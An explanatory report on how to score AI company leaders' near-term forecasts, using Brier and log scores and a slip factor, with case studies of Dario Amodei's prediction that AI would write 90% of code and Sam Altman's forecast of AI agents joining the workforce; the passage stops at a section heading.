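# Scoring the near-term predictions of AI company leaders

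## What is being scored, and how is a score worked out?

Leaders of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models often publicly predict what AI will be able to do and by when. Many of their best-known predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and most of those dates are still in the future. Other predictions had deadlines in 2025 or 2026, so anyone can now check them. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) might join the workforce that year. Forecasters, researchers and hobbyists keep score of such claims, partly out of interest in the claims themselves and partly to learn how much to trust the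 same leaders' AGI dates.

The company leaders, or insiders, are the chief executives, founders and senior officers of these firms. Besides Amodei and Altman, they include Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Researchers at the same companies make predictions too, but they count as staff.

An AGI date is the date by which a speaker expects AGI to exist. Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collected several given in 2025. Altman thought AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years. Amodei thought it "quite likely" that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks would arrive in two to three years. Hassabis said three to five years, but his benchmark was an AI that could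 invent a theory like relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. None of these periods has ended, and the four men were not all predicting the same kind of AI.

Taylor prefers specific near-term claims because she can evaluate them sooner, and she finds the term "AGI" less and less useful for stating predictions. Using near-term claims to judge a leader's predicted dates for AGI requires assuming that both rest on the same picture of AI progress. A leader could, for example, be wrong about how fast businesses adopt AI and still be right about how fast its abilities grow.

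### The parts of a checkable claim

For two strangers to grade a claim the same way, it needs four parts: an event, a population in which the event should occur, a deadline, and a level of confidence. Suppose the head of a company said on 1 January 2024, "Within a year, AI will be answering customers' emails." This claim fully specifies only the deadline.

| Part | In the sentence | A version that a grader could use |
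|---|---|---|
| Event | "answering" | AI writes and sends the reply, and no person edits it |
| Population | "customers' emails" | More than half of the emails that the 100 largest US retailers receive |
| Deadline | "within a year" | 31 December 2024 |
| Confidence | None | 70% |

The right-hand column lists resolution criteria, the written test that decides whether a prediction came true. Each entry can change the verdict. If AI answered nearly all emails at the speaker's own company but only a tenth of them at large retailers, the claim would be true for the company and false for the retailers. Someone who writes the test after the deadline already knows which version helps the speaker, so the test is most useful when the speaker writes it in advance.

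Some forecasters do include all four parts. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* (2026), from a university laboratory in Mexico, requires a probability between 5% and 95%, an exact date, and a verification criterion that the predictor supplies beforehand. The laboratory contrasts this with a 2024 journalistic collection that had no probabilities or criteria and gave only "In 2025" as a deadline. Informal remarks can also meet the standard. In 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. Few statements by company leaders have all four parts, as his short post does.

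### Hits, misses and probabilities

The simplest score is a count of hits and misses. State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten falsifiable predictions for the next twelve months, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits gives a score of 48%, and giving half credit for partial hits raises it to 57%. The treatment of borderline cases therefore changes the score by nine points, even though these forecasts were written to be graded.

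A count also treats every miss alike. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 55% chance and someone who gave it a 99% chance each get one miss, although the second was far more wrong. The score has to use the stated probability to tell them apart.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed such a score for weather forecasts. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

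Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. If the email claim, at 70%, comes true, the speaker scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Brier's own version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the modern number. He worked through ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On that scale, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another and gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

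The squaring makes the Brier score "proper". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting questions, gives the example of a rule where the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecaster says 17% and scores 0.72 on average, while one who exaggerates and says 5% scores 0.80. The Brier score does not reward such exaggeration, and Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". A speaker who believes 70% can expect a score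 of 0.21 by stating 70%, and a worse score of about 0.27 by stating 95%.

The log score is proper too, and it suits comparisons between two forecasters. It is the logarithm of *q*, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = log₂(*q*)

The score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a one-bit difference means one forecaster gave the actual outcome twice as much probability as the other did. (Metaculus uses natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.69.) Suppose the invented chief executive gave the email claim a 70% chance, an outside forecaster gave it 20%, and it failed. The executive had then given failure 30% and the outsider had given it 80%. Their scores are −1.74 and −0.32, so the outsider leads by about 1.4 bits.

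| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens (bits) | Log score if it does not (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | −0.62 | −1.51 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −6.64 |

The two rules differ most for forecasts near certainty. The Brier penalty for a wrong forecast is at most 1, while the log score has no lower limit. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by about a hundredth of a bit if the event happens and lowers it by more than three bits if it does not. A forecast of 100% scores minus infinity if the event does not happen. The claims that Taylor collected include a forecast of 100%, David Patterson's statement in 2025 that there was "zero chance we won't reach AGI by the end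 of next year". Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

### Slip factor

Brier and log scores need a probability, which company leaders seldom give, and neither score shows how late an event was. The slip factor measures lateness by dividing the time the event actually took by the time the forecaster said it would take. If the email claim allowed 12 months and the event came after 30, the slip factor is 2.5. If the event came after 9 months, the slip factor is 0.75, so the measure also shows when a forecaster was too cautious.

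When a deadline passes and the event has not happened, the actual time is unknown, so we can only work out a lower bound for the slip factor. If the event the invented speaker predicted has still not happened by 1 December 2026, 35 months after the remark, its slip factor is at least 35 ÷ 12, or about 2.9. The bound rises every month until the event happens, and if it never happens, the slip factor has no final value.

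Leaving out events that have not happened yet makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. Suppose three events are each predicted to happen within 12 months. One happens at 12 months, one at 18, and one still has not happened after 36. Dividing the time taken by the time predicted gives scores of 1, 1.5 and at least 3. The first two average 1.25, but all three average at least 1.8. The median, or middle score, is a safer summary because it is 1.5 however long the third event takes.

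The slip factor measures how late a prediction came true, which a count of hits and misses leaves out. In 2024, the commentator teortaxesTex predicted that a model as capable as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of chip memory by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor marked the claim "False, but close" because a DeepSeek model with similar test scores came out in the fourth quarter. OpenAI had announced o3 in late December 2024, so the predicted wait was about nine months and the actual wait was at most twelve. The prediction counts as a miss, but its slip factor, the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, is at most about 1.3.

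McLau's forecast about the Millennium problems shows how much the population matters. No o-series model solved one in 2025, and if the claim covers only those models, its slip factor has only a lower bound. If it covers AI in general, including mathematicians working with AI, the slip factor may already be final. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. If the proof holds, the slip factor on this broader reading is below 2.

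The slip factor does not account for how confident the forecaster was, and it magnifies errors on short deadlines. A three-month delay doubles the time on a three-month forecast but adds under 3% to a ten-year one. Slip factors from claims about the next six months therefore cannot be applied directly to claims about the next decade.

### Why one miss says little

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 65% chance happen 65% of the time, so a single miss at 65% is normal even for a good forecaster.

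Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker is well calibrated or that the speaker is overconfident, so that events given a 65% chance happen only half the time. A miss on one of these predictions has a probability of 35% if the speaker is well calibrated and 50% if the speaker is overconfident. After one miss, the listener's belief that the speaker is overconfident should rise only slightly, from 50% to about 59%.

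Ten claims are weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 65% chance each will see four or fewer of them happen about one time in ten. Distinguishing a true rate of 65% from a true rate of 50% with reasonable assurance (a gap of two standard errors) takes about forty independent claims. Predictions about AI require more because they are not independent, and one unexpected advance in AI models or one delay can change the outcome of many of them at once.

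For this reason Metaculus calls scores on individual questions "not very informative" and looks only at totals over many. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five probability bands and compared each band with how often it rained. In the top band, 80% to 100%, it rained half the time, and on that basis he suggested that the forecaster should adjust his scale. No company leader has put on record close to 85 comparable forecasts with numerical probabilities.

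### Who keeps the record

Taylor's yearly lists are among the longest-running collections. When she sees a prediction about AI, she sets an email reminder for its date, and when the date comes she points out whether it was accurate. Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions* assembled most of that year's reminders in order of target date, and she has returned to the older claims each year since. She calls the result a "convenience sample", meaning that she takes what comes her way and does not draw claims by any rule. Her verdicts on predictions about 2025 were these:

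| Forecaster | Made in | Claim, in brief | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | 2023 | AI would probably still fail a word puzzle, close to one she had posed, that people find easy | False |
| teortaxesTex | 2024 | An o3-level model in 256 gigabytes by the third quarter | False, but close |
| Jack Gallagher | 2024 | Developers would mostly stop using Adam, a standard training algorithm | Partially correct |
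| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau | 2024 | 60% that an o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | False |
| Victor Taelin | 2024 | His company would have an AI that proves theorems as well as he does | False |
| Gary Marcus | 2025 | No system would solve more than four tasks on a list of hard ones | Correct |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | False "in the relevant sense" |
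| @kimmonismus | 2025 | With six more months, the agent Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs | False |
| Miles Brundage | 2025 | AI would become capable of causing a very serious incident | Likely false |
| @chatgpt21 | 2025 | A score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam | False (the best was 37.2%) |

Nine of the eleven verdicts are some form of "false", and in eight of those nine the forecaster expected too much of AI. The exception is Taylor herself, who wrote that she had underestimated the progress of language models. The only plain "correct" went to Marcus, a critic of the industry, for predicting what AI would not do. Only two of the eleven forecasters, Musk and Amodei, lead a company that builds frontier models.

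Taylor grades by her own judgement and explains each verdict in a line or two. Readers dispute some of the verdicts in the comments, including the one on Amodei. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, uses a more formal method. Each claim has a written test, links to dated evidence with archived copies, and a history of every change of verdict. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check verdicts blind, presumably without seeing the Ledger's own grade. A claim can be a hit, missed, on track or pending, and only hits and misses count towards the total. The site also has a daily news feed, which links stories to relevant claims but keeps them separate from the graded evidence.

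On 4 September 2026 the Ledger had eleven claims. Five had verdicts, one hit and four misses. Three of the misses belong to company leaders: Amodei on code, Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Altman on agents in the workforce. The fourth is a 2016 remark about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The hit comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet against the researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A bettor can take such a bet at long odds without thinking the event likely, so even this hit is weak evidence of his confidence. The overall figure of "1 in 5" is therefore not a hit rate for company leaders, who had no hits among their three claims with verdicts.

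Hinton's entry also shows that a written test can measure something other than what was predicted. He said that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The Ledger tests whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and it cites a rise in their number from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Those figures settle the question of displacement, but not whether software read scans better than doctors, which is what Hinton predicted. The Ledger first entered the claim in June 2026, about five years after its deadline. Having two models apply the same test does not fix the problem, because they will agree about the headcount even if it is the wrong measure.

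### How the choice of claims fixes the hit rate

Taylor warns that people who make notable predictions about the near term are more likely to be those who expect AI to impress soon. An invented example shows how strongly this can affect a hit rate. A hundred people consider whether some striking event will happen this year. Fifty expect it and say so. The other fifty expect nothing unusual and say nothing, since "nothing much will happen" is hardly news. If the event doesn't happen, someone collecting the predictions finds fifty misses and no hits, although half of the people were right. If it does happen, the collector finds fifty hits. Either way, the hit rate reflects the outcome of one event and doesn't measure the group's judgement.

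A reader objected that *2023 in AI predictions* left out the many people who say AGI is not coming soon, some of whom give it less than a 1% chance by 2027 and would be badly wrong if it arrived by then. Taylor agreed that there was a selection effect. People around her made plenty of specific claims about short timelines, but she had trouble finding falsifiable claims for longer timelines. She added several to the list, including Ted Sanders's estimate that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely.

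Some inclusion rules determine the score in advance. Boys Who Cried AI's *Methodology & scope*, from an anonymous online archive, admits a prediction whose date has passed if "the predictor has been publicly falsified or has retracted", so the hit rate for closed entries is always zero. The Ledger has a milder filter. It logs the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. Its list also changes. The issue of 15 August 2026 had twelve claims, including a pending one about agents earning revenue that was gone three weeks later. The total stayed at one in five because open claims do not count, but a collector who can drop claims before their deadlines can also shape the later score.

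Timing can distort a count even when the list of claims is fixed. A claim that something will happen before 2030 can come true at any time until then, but it can't fail until 2030 arrives. Metaculus gives the example of a new human landing on the Moon. In 2027, a tally of the "before 2030" claims already settled would contain only hits, and a tally of the settled "not before 2030" claims would contain only misses. Counting each claim only once its deadline has arrived removes this distortion, and all five of the Ledger's verdicts meet that condition.

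The better protection is to fix the questions before anyone knows the answers, and to have someone other than the forecaster choose them. In December 2024 the blogger who writes Planned Obsolescence, which covers AI, registered her predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey by the forecasting group Sage. It had five questions about benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), four about OpenAI's risk categories, one about revenue and one about public attention. She was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI revenue. Someone collecting bold quotations would probably have found the first error and missed the second, because a low revenue guess attracts no attention at the time. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, also limits the grader's discretion by stating in advance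 what evidence would reverse each verdict.

No comparable survey covers company leaders, so their record has to come from interviews, essays and posts that someone chose to keep. Taylor's eleven verdicts and the Ledger's five overlap on Musk and Amodei, and some concern people who don't lead AI companies. Combining the two collections therefore yields only three distinct graded claims by company leaders.

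## Was AI writing 90% of code when Dario Amodei said it would be?

The 90% prediction comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the transcript of a public interview at the US think tank on 10 March 2025. The interviewer, Michael Froman, asked whether AI would help people do more or leave them without work, and Amodei used programming as his example. He said we are "not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He also said that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

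The two claims differ in confidence as well as in date. "I think we'll be there" means that Amodei expects the event, while "may" means only that he thinks it is possible. He gave no probability for either, although earlier in the interview he said he was 70% or 80% confident in another forecast, about models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners.

Amodei also said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, decide on the overall design, fit new code to other people's code and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while they did those parts, though he thought AI would eventually take them over too. His prediction was therefore about who writes the lines of code, so counting programmers' jobs can't test it.

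The six months ended on 10 September 2025 and the twelve months on 10 March 2026. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, so a grader has to choose an interpretation. He could have meant all code worldwide, new code at large technology firms, code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase, or all useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts. By September 2025, AI was writing far less than 90% of code worldwide, of code at Google, and of Anthropic's merged code. The prediction could have come true only under the interpretation that includes throwaway scripts.

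### Anthropic's code in autumn 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested the six-month claim in October 2025 in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* To be charitable, he counted only Anthropic's code. He thought the prediction looked substantially worse for professional software engineering as a whole.

He mainly tested the share of merged code that AI wrote. He left out code that models generate during their own training, synthetic training data, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. He was generous in counting code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort of work that employees sometimes do.

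Greenblatt relied on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic staff. He concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but that the company-wide average was much lower, "more like 50%". He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counted, including scripts run only once. He also thought this broader share was hard to measure, and expected small changes in what was included to make a big difference. At a conference called The Curve, an Anthropic employee had put the company's share at 90%, which Greenblatt came to consider "straightforwardly false".

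Private conversations are weak evidence for a number, but figures Anthropic released later support the estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. A straight line between those points gives roughly 40% in September 2025. If the share had already been 90% that September, it would probably have had to fall over the next eight months, while the models were improving.

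### A little over one bit

Greenblatt also estimated how wrong the prediction was. He took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's median estimate was about 4.5 months, which he thought implied about a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. Greenblatt had predicted that it would not, and by October he expected it to take 9 to 15 months in total. He guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if he had written down his own probabilities beforehand.

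If Amodei gave success 65%, he gave failure 35%. On the log score, someone who gave failure 70%, twice as much, gains exactly one bit:

log₂(0.70 ÷ 0.35) = log₂(2) = 1

A forecaster who gave the prediction an 80% chance of failing gains about 1.2 bits, and one who was certain it would fail gains only 1.5, so the miss was modest by this measure.

The result depends on the 65%, which Greenblatt inferred and Amodei never stated. If "I think we'll be there" meant 90%, Amodei gave failure only a 10% chance, and the forecaster who gave it 70% gains 2.8 bits. The calculation also stops at six months, and the forecast did worse as the wait went on. Suppose Amodei's probability that AI was still writing less than 90% of code halved every 4.5 months, the simplest curve with the median Greenblatt used. He would then have given about a 12% chance that the wait would last more than 14 months, until May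 2026. Someone who gave that outcome 50% would be about two bits ahead of him.

### Amodei's defence

In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He said people thought the prediction had failed because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. He was right that the prediction was about code rather than jobs, and the transcript from March shows that he expected programmers to stay. But Greenblatt's objection was about lines of code, and if the true figure was 70%, the prediction was false.

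In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei answered "On many teams" and added that it was not uniform.

That answer is much weaker than the original claim. Suppose teams producing a third of Anthropic's code had reached 90%, while the whole company was at 50%. The other teams would then average only 30%. Journalists reported the stronger statement, and Greenblatt blamed Amodei for not clearly correcting it. He was more concerned about Amodei's failure to admit the miss than about the over-optimistic forecast. He advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff figures unless something more official backed them. He also praised Amodei for making a prediction that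 others could check, and worried that criticism like his own would discourage company leaders from making more.

Amodei defended the claim again in early 2026, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said it had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many users of its models. He said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, though it was about eleven months old. He also called writing 90% of lines a "very weak criterion" and again complained that people had taken him to mean 90% fewer engineers.

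A claim about "some places" is much easier to satisfy than one about "the code", since a single company is enough. Even so, merged code at Anthropic does not seem to have reached 90% by then, given that the figure for May 2026 was more than 80%. The defence is stronger if throwaway code counts. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. Neither Amodei nor Greenblatt gave a measurement of this broader share, so it is unclear whether it had reached 90% by 10 September 2025.

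### When Anthropic's merged code reached 90%

Greenblatt had urged Anthropic to publish the share in an official document and explain what it counted. Anthropic did both for its May 2026 figure, which is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The company considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines it does not attribute to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote.

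Excluding auto-generated code could change the result considerably. If Claude wrote 82% of the merged lines, conventional software generated 9%, and people typed the remaining 9%, then Claude wrote 90% of the lines that came from either Claude or people. By that count, Anthropic might have reached 90% by May 2026 or slightly earlier.

Anthropic's own figure had passed 90% by September 2026, according to the Brazilian technology site TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 2 November as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. A company can be liable for false statements in such a filing, so the figure deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's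 *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) describes it as a share of contributions to the codebase, which suggests merged code. If it counts separate changes rather than lines, the September figure is not quite comparable with the one for May.

Merged code at Anthropic therefore probably reached 90% between May and September 2026, about 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. The slip factor is between 3 and 4 if his prediction is taken as 4.5 months, or between 2.3 and 3 if it is taken as the full six months. Greenblatt's range of 9 to 15 months ended in June 2026, so he was much closer than Amodei, though his prediction may also have been slightly early.

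### Google, Microsoft, Meta and the rest of the world

Google reached high shares more slowly than Amodei's prediction required. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The share had been 50% the previous autumn. Google's share in April 2026 was thus about the same as Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2025, and it was still short of 90% six weeks after the twelve-month deadline. Microsoft had started lower, at 20% to 30% in April 2025 by the estimate of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. The evidence for OpenAI is less precise. Fortune (2026) named an OpenAI staff member who posts as Roon among the prominent engineers who had largely given up coding by hand by January 2026, but one engineer's habits don't show how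 much of the company's code AI wrote.

For the whole industry, the best evidence on 2025 is a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The 1,149 respondents, who wrote code or managed developers, estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed that year. Because that includes assistance, the share that AI wrote was presumably lower. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports an AI-generated share of 47% for 2026, from a survey by JetBrains, which also makes programming tools.

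Averaging AI's share of code across programmers can understate its share of all lines, because the heaviest users of AI may also produce the most code. Suppose one programmer contributes 1,000 lines, 40% of them written by AI, and another contributes 10,000 lines, 95% of them written by AI. The average of the two shares is 67.5%, but AI wrote 90% of the lines.

This effect appears to have become large by 2026. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. If people were committing no more than in 2025 and AI agents accounted for all of the growth, agents would have made over 90% of commits. That is a high-end guess, since people may also have committed more, and an agent's commit can be tiny or part of a project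 that nobody uses. Still, we can't tell from the survey figure of 47% whether the worldwide share had reached 90% by 2026. It is much clearer that the share had not reached 90% in September 2025, because even Google and Anthropic, two of the most enthusiastic users, were at about 50%.

| Reading | Nearest figure to September 2025 | Nearest figure to March 2026 | When it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
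| All code worldwide | 42%, survey average for 2025, including assisted code | 47%, survey from 2026 | Not on the surveys; disputable by mid-2026 |
| New code at Google | 50% in autumn 2025 | 75% in April 2026 | After April 2026, if at all |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 (Greenblatt's estimate) | More than 80% in May 2026 | Probably between May and September 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 90% or more (leaders' estimates) | Unclear, possibly in 2025 |

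Mark Zuckerberg made a similar prediction with a lower threshold and a longer deadline. In a podcast interview in April 2025, he guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI work within 12 to 18 months, specifying that he did not mean autocomplete. That period ended in October 2026. Unlike Amodei, he said whose code he was talking about. AI was writing more than half of the code at both Google and Anthropic by spring 2026, so Zuckerberg was probably right, but scoring his prediction requires a figure from Meta's own AI teams. If Amodei had used the same threshold and deadline, he would have been right about both Google and Anthropic.

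### "Essentially all" code by March 2026

No company's measured share was close to "essentially all" on 10 March 2026. The best support for the claim came from Anthropic's staff. In January Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, wrote that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months. He said he had submitted 22 sets of changes the day before and 27 the day before that, and no longer made even small edits by hand. He told Fortune that the share across the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%".

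Four months later, Anthropic measured AI's share of merged lines at more than 80%. Gaps in its tracking may explain part of the difference between that figure and Cherny's claim. Cherny may also have included scripts, or generalised from the engineers who used AI most. His remark and the one at The Curve both went well beyond the best available figure for merged code, so staff statements are not a reliable way to date when AI began writing 90% of code.

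Amodei said only that this "may" happen, so even a clear failure would not make his statement false. Greenblatt, who was otherwise critical, pointed out that people often misreport it as a firm prediction. The fair conclusion is that Amodei raised a possibility that did not come about on time, at least in merged code. The figure of over 90% for September 2026 does not show that it has come about at Anthropic since.

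Amodei made a more ambitious prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, saying that AI might be doing most or all of software engineering work, from start to finish, in six to twelve months. That prediction remains open until January 2027.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure of productivity

AI's share of code can rise without people writing any less. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, and AI then makes tests, charts and small tools so easy to produce that she adds 900 lines of them a day. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she still writes her 100 lines, and the product may be only slightly better. Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. But a line in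 one of those fixes counts the same toward AI's share as a line of code for a chart that someone looks at once.

Anthropic's own figures show that the share of code written by AI only loosely tracks output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In the third quarter, according to 金融界, code per engineer exceeded 45 times the 2024 level. Volume had apparently grown more than fivefold in a quarter, while Claude's share rose only from more than 80% to more than 90%. At 45 times the 2024 volume, the code Claude didn't write could still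 be more than four times what an engineer produced in 2024.

Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. If it takes 30% of the working day and AI cuts that time by 90%, the same work takes 73% as long, and output rises by about 37%. Greenblatt guessed that if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive, but most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work.

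Someone also has to check the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to finished software. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Anthropic has also reported that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code.

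Amodei agrees that lines of code are a poor guide. He described to Patel a scale that runs from AI writing 90% of lines, to writing all of them, to doing 90% and then all of the tasks that software engineers do today, and finally to 90% less demand for engineers. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on tasks rather than lines, which Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press described in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. About 90% of the company's model research and development involved "collaboration" with Claude, meaning the model could do large pieces of the work under close human direction. The share that Claude led, completing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, rose from zero in February 2026 to 26% in August.

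## Did AI agents join the workforce in 2025, as Sam Altman said they might?

Company leaders expected AI to take on other jobs besides programming. In *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, Altman (2025) wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce' and ...".

By the end of 2025, some programmers were handing agents most of their coding. Agents for other office work were slow and often failed, and there was little good evidence that agents of any kind had changed what companies produced. Altman's prediction was vague enough that some people have used these facts to call it wrong and others to call it partly right.

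### What the sentence commits Altman to

| Words | Lenient test | Strict test | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" | Altman thought it possible | Altman expected it | He gave no probability |
| "the first AI agents" | Some agents, in one line of work | Agents across office work | Lenient test met |
| "join the workforce" | Staff hand whole tasks to agents every day | Managers assign projects to agents as they would to a person | Lenient test met in programming |
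| "materially change the output of companies" | A few companies produce clearly more | National productivity figures jump | Lenient test unproven, strict test almost certainly failed |

Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so his statement would not have been wrong even if none had. It also can't be given a Brier score, because he gave no probability. But he did write "we believe", and in the previous sentence he wrote that OpenAI is "now confident" it knows how to build AGI, so readers had some reason to take the statement as a forecast.

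The word "first" makes Altman's prediction much easier to meet. *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes a podcast released on 6 January 2025 in which Altman contrasted an agent that can program for three hours with one that can do what takes a whole organisation many years. He suspected that the second would need new kinds of model. The "first" agents of 2025 were presumably closer to the three-hour programmer. But Altman joined the two parts of his prediction with "and", so the agents also had to change what companies produced.

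### Kevin Weil's firmer version

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, sounded more certain. According to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), he said at Davos on 21 January 2025 that he thought this was the year ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. He added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question". He repeated the prediction in Las Vegas on 11 March, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025).

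If Weil meant only that OpenAI's software would be able to do such things, he was right almost immediately. Two days after he spoke in Davos, OpenAI released a "research preview" of Operator, an agent that uses websites by typing and clicking. Axios' *AI+* newsletter (2025) described the demonstrations as offering only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries.

If Altman meant that people could hand over their errands and forget about them, his prediction fared badly. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser, in July. Newport's New Yorker article *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025* quotes a reviewer who found that the agent could take seconds or even minutes to make a simple click or search. On one real-estate site, it spent nearly 15 minutes trying to choose a price from a drop-down menu.

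Because Weil was so confident, his score depends heavily on the reading. If "no question" means 99%, his Brier score is 0.0001 on the first reading and 0.98 on the second.

### The case for a miss

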